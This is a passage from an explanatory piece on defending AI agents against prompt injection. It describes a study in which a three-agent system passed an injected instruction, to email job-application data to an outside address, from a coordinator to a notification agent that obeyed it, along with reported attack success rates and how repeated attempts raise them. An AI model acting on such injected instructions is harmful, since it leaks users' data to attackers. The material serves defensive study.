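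A guarantee for one agent can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applications on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent correctly treated this text as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's planning model read the injected instruction and added the email to its plan.

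Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this flaw by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the fix. The difference between 0.2% and zero matters because an attacker who knew about the flaw could exploit it deliberately. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

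AI companies mostly report measured rates of this kind. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 says that no attacks on its browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the result would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, at 95% confidence. But real attackers don't choose their attacks at random, and they can keep trying. In a separate test of coding agents, Narisetty and colleagues report that the success rate against the older Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

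Repeated attempts don't help against Alice's fenced summariser, because the monitor blocks every injected fetch. But Opus 5's rates were measured on agents that can decide what to do next based on what they have just read, and the fence theorem doesn't cover those agents.
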